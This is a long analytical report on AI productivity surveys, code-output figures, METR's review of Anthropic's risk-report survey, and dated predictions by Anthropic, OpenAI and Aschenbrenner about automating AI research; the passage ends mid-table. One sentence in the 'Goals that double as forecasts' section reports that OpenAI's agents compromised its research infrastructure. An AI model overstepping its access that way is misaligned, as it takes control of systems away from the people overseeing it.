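The 4x figure is for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's April system card reports a wide range of answers with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives a median of about 4x for the 130 members of its research teams who answered in March. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction should exclude much of the extra work that complicates the 2025 figure.

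However, it was an informal, optional poll on Slack with multiple-choice answers. The question included an example with an uplift of 1.25x, which may have lowered the answers. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat below 4x, because many respondents had probably not thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

The closest outside comparison is METR's spring survey, which found medians of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. Anthropic's question was closer to the ones about value, and on that comparison its staff reported two to three times as much uplift as outsiders did. Some of that difference may be real, since Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview before the public did.

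### Means, medians and geometric means

The reported uplifts vary so much that the choice of average matters. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of five answers is the fifth root of their product. The table shows all three averages for two invented surveys of five people that differ in only one answer.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
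|---|---|---|---|
| 1x, 2x, 4x, 8x, 16x | 6.2x | 4x | 4x |
| 1x, 2x, 4x, 8x, 64x | 15.8x | 5.3x | 4x |

One very high answer can more than double the arithmetic mean without moving the median. The geometric mean is affected less than the arithmetic mean but more than the median. In the February survey, the mean gain was 152% and the highest answer was 700%. If only one person gave that answer, the other 15 had a mean gain of 115%, and excluding it would lower the average uplift from 2.5x to about 2.2x.

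In the March poll, the median and the geometric mean were about the same, so a few extreme answers did not produce the 4x figure. But if nearly everyone overestimated their uplift, every average would be too high.

Even accurate answers would not be enough to work out how much AI speeds up a whole lab. If the five people in the first row did equal amounts of independent work, their combined output would rise by the arithmetic mean of their speed-ups, 6.2x. If a project instead needed a week of unaided work from each of them in turn, AI would cut it from five weeks to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or 1.94 weeks. That is a speed-up of only 2.6x, because the person whom AI doesn't help still takes a week.

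### How far to believe 4x

Redwood Research thought a labour uplift of 4x very unlikely. Its low-confidence estimate was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It believed that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail also put the uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If the uplift had really been 4x, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, would have cut his median time to an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

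Greenblatt would prefer a survey of employees who understand the different definitions of uplift to one of a representative sample of staff. This would reduce confusion about the question, but people who study AI forecasting may share opinions about the answer. An outside organisation could do both surveys, and a large difference between the results would show how much the wording matters.

Anthropic had its own reasons not to treat the 4x as a fourfold speed-up in research. Within weeks of getting Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. This is good evidence that staff can be too impressed by a new model, but Anthropic checked only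 the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its overall progress by less than 2x, and that reaching 2x would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x rather than 4x. If progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power, 40x uplift produces 2x progress when the exponent is about 0.19, and 4x uplift then produces only 1.3x progress. Redwood Research's formula gives about 1.75x progress for 4x uplift. Greenblatt was very skeptical of Anthropic's estimate if "uplift" meant that everyone worked faster. The estimate makes more sense if Anthropic thought the survey answers greatly overstated the labour uplift, but then the 4x figure doesn't measure that uplift.

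### METR's review of the February survey

Anthropic had also used the survey of 16 people in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five people initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

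In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR also prepared a second version of the review that assumed Anthropic would correct this, but the other problems remained.

The worst problem was that the most negative answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who all thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought there was none. The options were far too coarse to support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

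The survey's framing may have pushed answers in the same direction. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level out or in. The table with the key question had a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. METR had no reason to think that the pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

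METR considered the small sample a minor issue. A larger one would not have fixed the coarse answer options, and METR also doubted that respondents could judge the limits of a model they had barely used. It agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research.

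The biases METR identified in this survey would make AI look less capable, while those in the productivity surveys probably make it look more useful, so the same correction for overconfidence can't simply be applied to both. The two kinds of survey also measure different things, since, as METR pointed out, AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing any researcher, for example by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction.

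Anthropic repeated the replacement question for Mythos Preview in April with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not follow up this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. About the same share of people had taken the possibility seriously for Opus 4.6 before any follow-up. The answers hardly changed between the two models even though the reported uplift rose a good deal, perhaps because faster coding doesn't fix the weaknesses respondents named. They said Mythos Preview was worse than a junior researcher at managing vague week-long tasks, checking its work and understanding the company's priorities.

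### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and reached eight times its earlier level in the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, but this makes little difference because most of the increase came after 2025. It matters more that the 8x figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. Anthropic calls it the output of "the typical engineer", but a minority who produce enormous amounts of code could raise the average even if most people's output rose much less.

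Anthropic accepts that the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an extreme example it gives of the work behind the figure, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Such errors are worth fixing, but the company did not gain four years of research if nobody would otherwise have spent that time on them.

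### From code to research speed

Kwa used the 8x figure to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing. For this estimate, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with coding, that researchers divide their time sensibly, and that a line of code is as useful as it was before. Kwa also assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, roughly the median answer among people Kwa had asked.

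The parameter σ measures how well code can stand in for other work. In the simplest case (σ = 1), labour uplift is the increase in code output raised to the power of the old coding share, which gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. Kwa then varied σ.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent on code | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

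The labour uplift depends surprisingly little on σ. If code is a poor substitute for other work (low σ), researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI sped up coding enormously, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute (high σ), they will spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding cancel out almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. For other increases, the uplift depends more on σ.

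The calculation also rules out fixed proportions, under which code output could have doubled at most. Even at σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa found implausible.

The result depends much more on the old coding share than on σ. With 8x as much code, the labour uplift is 2.3x if the share is 40%, as in this report's earlier example, and 2x if it is a third. Kwa kept the share at 50% for simplicity but was quite uncertain about it.

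With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, a labour uplift of 2.83x gives a software progress multiplier of about 1.8x. If algorithms account for half to two thirds of overall progress, AI makes overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress.

### Objections to the calculation

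AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines with AI as without it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the 8x figure by 1.83 leaves about 4.4x. Kwa combined this with a model in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code, and got a labour uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

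Kwa doubted that longer code explained most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5x the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8x and then 8x in the next two quarters. The newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. But people who use very fast models may stop reading the code, and then have less reason to keep it short.

Many of the extra lines may also be barely useful. Kwa gave examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Nate Rush, who had worked on METR's trial, thought AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it might have very little value. After adjusting for both, Anthropic would have only about 2.5 times as much useful code as before. The same formula then gives a labour uplift of 1.6x and a software progress multiplier of 1.3x. Rush thought a 2x labour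 uplift was plausible but objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure.

Replies to Kwa's post also noted that much of the new code may be for products such as Claude Code. Such code can help the company win customers, but it does little for the next model. Employees also know that people inside and outside the company pay attention to code output, which can influence them even though Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code.

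The same commenters also questioned Kwa's use of the 8x to estimate σ. Kwa assumed that researchers would not waste their time and concluded that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. Someone who thinks it is a poor substitute could conclude instead that researchers are writing too much code. The number of lines can't show which conclusion is right, but records of how researchers spend their time would help. One commenter also proposed an experiment in which AI removes every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does. Comparing how much each sample shrinks would show how much longer AI code is than human code that does the same thing.

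If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, the estimated labour uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Anthropic has some evidence that its models can help researchers decide what to do next. It asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when researchers had gone off course. An AI judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who followed every suggestion would abandon many good decisions, so the benefit depends on recognising which suggestions to follow.

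After allowing for the objections, Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5x. A figure near 2x seems more likely, because longer code, low-value code and product work all lower the result, and little evidence suggests that help with non-coding work was large enough to offset them. That is still a big effect, well above Redwood Research's 1.55x from the spring.

### A constant bias and a growing one

The average in Anthropic's staff surveys rose about 2.7-fold, from 1.5x in August 2025 to about 4x in March 2026. As with METR's survey, that ratio would still be right if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times.

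The reported gain above 1x rose sixfold, from 0.5 to 3. But if everyone overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true gain started at zero. The AI Futures Project extrapolates this gain when it forecasts an Automated Coder, so even a constant bias could distort the growth rate it uses.

The two surveys are hard to compare. The highest answer available in August was "over 100%", while the typical answer in March was 4x. The August survey asked engineers and researchers from across the company how much more they got done, whereas the March survey asked research teams about projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic also reported a plain average for August but a geometric mean and median for March. Some of the apparent growth could come from these changes, particularly the removal of the "over 100%" cap.

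The bias may also have grown. As coding gets easier, people do more work that they would never have done by hand, which makes it harder to estimate what they would have produced without AI. They also lose the recent experience of working without AI that they need for the comparison. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Kwa also expected the distortion from people spending too much time on code to grow with uplift, since coding with AI can be fun.

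The code counts give a rough check on the trend in the surveys. When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code in 2025, their merged pull requests rose by 67%, which gives a labour uplift of about 1.3x under Kwa's formula. The 5.8x increase in code by the first quarter of 2026 gives 2.4x. Uplift therefore rose by a factor of about 1.9 in the code counts, compared with 2.7 in the surveys. Pull requests and lines of code are different units, and longer code could account for some of the rise, but the code counts and the surveys both show a large increase in less than a year. AI probably did become much more useful at Anthropic over that period, though the surveys are probably inaccurate about the size of the increase.

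## Dated predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. That month Anthropic also predicted when AI would match Nobel Prize winners, and in October OpenAI set dates for an AI research intern and a full AI researcher. The deadlines for the code prediction and the research intern have passed. Those for Nobel-level AI and the full researcher fall in 2027 and 2028.

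### Amodei's 90% of code

At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 11 March, Amodei said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", "I think we'll be there in three to six months". That prediction was therefore due by 11 September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", which is much harder to get wrong because of the "may". The transcript is on CFR's page for *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

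Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The host had asked about employment, and he used programming as an example of what would happen to jobs in general, so the natural reading is all professional code. On that reading the prediction failed badly. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, puts AI's share of code at about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025 and much the same for Salesforce. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 attributed about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub to AI, and a smaller share in other countries.

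After the six months ended, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is poor evidence, but it agrees with the other figures. None of these figures comes from exactly September 2025, but that hardly matters because the share would have had to triple for the prediction to come true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as "Missed".

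Amodei later defended the prediction as a statement about Anthropic and some of its customers. Ryan Greenblatt tested this more charitable reading in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025 and based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees.

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei |
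| October 2025 | About 50% of merged code | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by Nolan |
| May 2026 | More than 80% of merged code | Anthropic |

In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams, but not uniformly. Greenblatt believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every single-use script would bring the company's total closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the prediction that way.

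Anthropic missed the deadline too, though by much less than the industry did. Greenblatt expected the company to reach 90% of merged code between nine and 15 months after the prediction, or between December 2025 and June 2026. The published figures don't show whether it had by May 2026, since that month's "more than 80%" could be 82% or 95%. They do show that people inside the company overestimate the share. In January Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%" for the whole company, while the top of the spokesperson's range was 90%.

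Greenblatt treated Amodei's words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. He thought he would have earned a little over one bit of credit for doubting the forecast, which means giving a little over twice Amodei's probability to what happened. If Amodei's forecast allowed a 35% chance of a miss, Greenblatt's would have allowed a little over 70%. That difference is modest, and Greenblatt's bigger complaint in the post is that Amodei called the prediction true instead of slightly late.

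The share of code written by AI is also a weak guide to how much faster anyone works. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would gain less than 2x even with AI writing 90% of the code, because much of the extra code is worth little. One reader was surprised and expected at least 4x, since developers are still responsible for what they merge. The bottleneck formula gives a result closer to Greenblatt's guess. If AI wrote 90% of the code and took up none of the engineers' time, coding would become ten times as fast, but with coding at 40% of the work, the labour uplift would be only 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6x. For the uplift to reach 4x, engineers would have to have been spending 83% of their time on code. Amodei made a related point in September, when he complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

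### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman announced two goals for OpenAI in a livestream on 28 October 2025. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes them as an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The second deadline is March 2028. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Altman called the second goal an "internal goal" and said "We may totally fail at this goal".

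On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Earlier descriptions sounded more ambitious. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse the data and make small scientific discoveries. OpenAI's definition specifies human direction instead of autonomy and doesn't mention discoveries. The earlier account drew on an article in MIT Technology Review, so journalists may have supplied some of the ambition.

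The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completes one three-day task in ten "can" carry out such tasks, as can one that completes nine in ten. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. This is accurate, and no outside group has checked the result as METR checked Anthropic's research speed.

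OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those whose outcome was unclear. For example, if 40 out of 100 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were unclear, the published success rate would be 57%, however many of the unclear ones had actually succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are still much shorter than "a few days".

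OpenAI published a sequel on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier". It estimates how often agents finished tasks with no human help. The percentages below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last row comes from fitting the success curve from METR's time horizon work to these percentages, which places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

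| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |

The implied horizon doubled about every five months. This estimate is rough because two points determine the curve and the 50% mark lies near or below the edge of the data. But the same curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply for OpenAI's real tasks.

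OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so better models are not the only possible reason for the rise. The success rate would go up if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it, and down if they came to trust agents with harder work. OpenAI had also changed its method, so the November percentages can't be compared with those from September.

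Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. In September, OpenAI pointed out that the least automatable tasks would take up a growing share of researchers' effort. A lab with such agents would save some time on monitoring but still need its engineers to write the serving code.

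A human intern who finished about a third of one-day tasks alone, and more with help, could still be useful, so OpenAI's announcement is consistent with its November data, by its own definition. The more ambitious version of the claim, with autonomous experiments and small discoveries, is harder to support. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of the GPT-6 Astra model. But they also described something close to a small discovery, saying that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

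OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, the agents provide a labour uplift of at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7x, because making people faster is worth more than hiring more of them. With Redwood Research's exponents, an uplift of about 1.3x would make up for losing 30% of the compute. Respondents may have been reluctant to give up colleagues even in theory, and few people have practice at trading compute for software. Even so, both implied uplifts are far below the 4x that Anthropic's research staff reported in March.

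### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic stated its most ambitious prediction with varying certainty in March 2025. In recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its blog post about the recommendations, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". At the CFR event that month, Amodei said with 70 or 80% confidence that he expected AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years". Together, these predictions ranged from late 2026 to 2029.

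In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Greenblatt took the blog post literally and assumed it meant a probability of about 50%. He started from the description of powerful AI in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which says it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

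Greenblatt derived three testable abilities from this description. Powerful AI could do practically all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people had done it. It could also do practically all the remote work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that don't require physical presence. Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

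Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of appearing by the deadline, while Anthropic gave it 50%. Its appearance would favour Anthropic's forecast by more than eight to one, but its absence would favour Greenblatt's by less than two to one. A single miss would therefore be only weak evidence about which forecaster to trust, and Greenblatt looked for intermediate steps that would distinguish the two views sooner.

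Anthropic had not published any such steps, so he took them from AI 2027, where AI of this level arrives in September 2027. He judged that the world was about four months behind the scenario in October 2025. At the scenario's pace, AI of this level was therefore 27 months away, but a deadline of March 2027 allowed only 17. He got these steps by compressing the scenario's events into about 60% of the time, with some adjustments by judgement.

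| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks inside the company that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does practically all research engineering | All |
| February 2027 | AI does practically all AI research | All |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to roughly match the March row, with engineers sped up 1.75x and AI completing tasks nearly a day long.

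The speed-up predicted for March arrived almost on time. In spring, Greenblatt estimated a 1.75x speed-up for research engineering at Anthropic. He had forecast that figure for December, so he was about eight months too cautious on this measure. Progress then fell behind the predicted steps. In August he estimated a 1.7x speed-up for AI researchers' work as a whole, and engineers would need to have gained far more than everyone else to be at 3x, let alone 5x. OpenAI's survey also suggests a speed-up below 2x.

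Task length is harder to judge because it depends on whose tasks are used. Greenblatt guessed that an AI's time horizon on real engineering inside a company was half of METR's figure. Claude Opus 4.6 would then have had a horizon of six hours in February, not far from the step for March. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of one working week would fall to two and a half working days, far short of the many months in the step for September. OpenAI's own data imply a horizon of only about 2.2 hours in October, which is shorter than even the March step and Greenblatt's forecast for December.

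One of the tasks Greenblatt chose for June allows a closer comparison. By then, AI was supposed to usually succeed at writing fast, production-ready software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip. OpenAI's 25% success rate is for the same broad kind of work, two to four months later. OpenAI's category probably includes messier requests than Greenblatt's self-contained example, so the match is loose, but 25% is still far below what "usually" implies.

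Nothing published by early December suggests that any company has automated research engineering. OpenAI wrote in November that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and could be well out of date by now.

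Some evidence supports Anthropic's prediction. Amodei's essay lists proving unsolved theorems among the abilities of powerful AI, and in October OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. His description therefore came true on schedule in mathematics. AI also reached a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by May, earlier than the end-of-year date implied by the trend Greenblatt relied on.

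The speed of Anthropic's own progress is the hardest fact for Greenblatt's side to explain. He had written that making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and the AI Futures Project derived a 70% speedup from METR's November assessment. If both are right, Anthropic's engineers would be past the 5x step for September, which is very hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1.7x for researchers in August. Either AI was responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thought, or modest help to researchers speeds up progress much more than Greenblatt assumed.

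Even if it is the latter, powerful AI by early 2027 looks unlikely. Greenblatt thought one to four years could pass between automating engineering and automating everything else a remote worker does, and AI might be slow to master the last few skills that engineering itself requires. Slow progress on those last skills would produce a spread like the one between 79% and 25% at OpenAI. Greenblatt had also said in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the steps, he would shorten his own timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

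### Goals that double as forecasts

A company can do a lot to make its own prediction come true. OpenAI reorganised its research around the intern, according to AI Productivity. Anthropic can raise the share of code that Claude writes by encouraging staff to use Claude for everything, and Greenblatt suspected that this had already inflated the figure. Meeting such a prediction shows that the company could do what it predicted. It is weaker evidence that the company understands how fast AI is improving in general, so it is a poor reason to trust the company's next predicted date.

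Missing a goal is just as ambiguous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the company's dates as goals that "may be quite wrong", and Greenblatt could not tell to what extent March 2028 was a prediction. An ambitious manager may set a target with a 30% chance of success, and missing it would not be a forecasting error, so nobody can score the date without a stated probability.

A company may also decide to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki was calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules. That summer, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside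 frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if companies agreed to pace their work. If there is no automated researcher by 2028, it could be because the problem was hard or because OpenAI chose to wait.

In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI's underlying progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may be a fair description of a long trend, but a prediction about the next three to six months can hardly fail with a margin of one or two years.

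OpenAI's task data show how easily the 2028 goal, like the intern goal, could end in doubt about whether it was met. Between March and October, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds kept rising at those rates until March 2028, agents would complete about 92% of the tasks in each group without help. Agents that good would make superb interns, but the result would not show that AI could choose which problems to work on. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents did. The company currently describes the automated researcher as working "under human supervision", which doesn't specify how many of those choices people would still make. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing the tasks, the required success rate and the name of an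 outside judge well before the deadline.

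## Situational Awareness and the wider field of forecasters

Progress ran at about 65% of AI 2027's pace in the February grading and 70–90% in August. AI 2027's record has to be judged against those of other forecasters. The closest comparison is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted automated AI researchers for the same year but published ten months earlier and used a different argument.

### Counting orders of magnitude

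In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute". This is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains with ten times as much compute and uses an algorithm that needs a tenth as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises a hundredfold.

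Training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about 3.2x a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 60,000x from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was 100,000x, within a range of 1,000x to 1,000,000x. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, and he likened it to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. He thought another increase of that size made it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

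Aschenbrenner expected more progress from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps. The models of 2024 could do only the equivalent of a few minutes' thinking, had no information about the company they were deployed in and could barely use a computer. He thought fixing this would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues, but he found the gains hard to express as effective compute.

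Situational Awareness extrapolates from measurable growth rates to an AI researcher by analogy with school years. The compute figures don't show how many orders of magnitude that would take. Aschenbrenner acknowledged large error bars, mainly because companies were running out of text to train on, and saw "a very real chance things stall out". But he also wrote that "We are on course for AGI by 2027", by which he meant AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

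Aschenbrenner's date doesn't depend on AI speeding up research beforehand, whereas the date in AI 2027 partly does. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he put the acceleration after the arrival of automated researchers, who could then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. The small research speed-up of 2025, which gave AI 2027 its worst score on lab automation, is therefore weak evidence about his forecast.

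### The audits after one and two years

An audit of public data in June 2025 found most of the inputs roughly on trend. Four large technology companies planned to invest about $320 billion that year, not all of it in AI, while the essay implied $300 billion for AI worldwide. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, below the 300,000 the trend implied. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models appeared to have used a third to a half of the compute the trend implied, and xAI's Grok 3 about twice as much.

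The audit estimated algorithmic gains of 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, with Aschenbrenner's forecast of 0.5 in the middle. This is a weak test because very different forecasts would also have fallen within the range, which runs from a sixfold gain over four years to a 1,600-fold gain. The estimate also relied on published claims about new training methods, and one reader objected that few such methods are ever adopted.

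Two more audits, from March and the middle of 2026, agreed that AI capabilities were on track and that investment had met or beaten the forecast. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude gathered much of the evidence for both. The later audit also took its verdict on compute from the June 2025 audit.

The two audits disagreed about which of Aschenbrenner's predictions was furthest off. The March audit chose revenue, because he had predicted an annualised $100 billion by mid-2026 and the highest figure it found was $60 billion. The later audit also found revenue behind his forecast, but the only prediction it rated "wrong" was that open models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. Open Chinese models were then three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A critic replied that a lead of that size was still considerable, and that investors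 evidently thought so too.

The verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast soon changed. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. But the forecast was for a single large company, and Anthropic was at around $65 billion in September. If its revenue doubled every six months, the rate Aschenbrenner had assumed for AI revenue, it would pass $100 billion in about January 2027, half a year later than he forecast.

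*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) splits the essay into more predictions than the mid-2026 audit did. A repost of it, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), gives the tally as eight technology and infrastructure predictions confirmed and eight others falsified. The confirmed ones include the forecast that electric power, not chips, would limit American datacenters. The totals depend on how finely each auditor divided the text, so this even split is hard to compare with the mid-2026 audit's three on track and one wrong.

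Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund based on the essay's thesis (Fortune, 2026), and its trades in Nvidia and gas turbines made money. Those profits are evidence that the expected spending on chips and power happened, but they don't show what the chips would produce, which is the doubtful part of the argument.

None of the audits could settle whether AI would do a researcher's job by 2027. The mid-2026 audit left the prediction open because nobody had demonstrated AI carrying out research from start to finish. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of their four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. They would have to improve on that very substantially in little more than a year to meet Aschenbrenner's date.

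### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, allows a cleaner comparison because everyone answered the same questions. It opened in late 2024 and asked for predictions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters claimed professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They were therefore much closer in outlook to AI 2027 than a random group of experts would have been.

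| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
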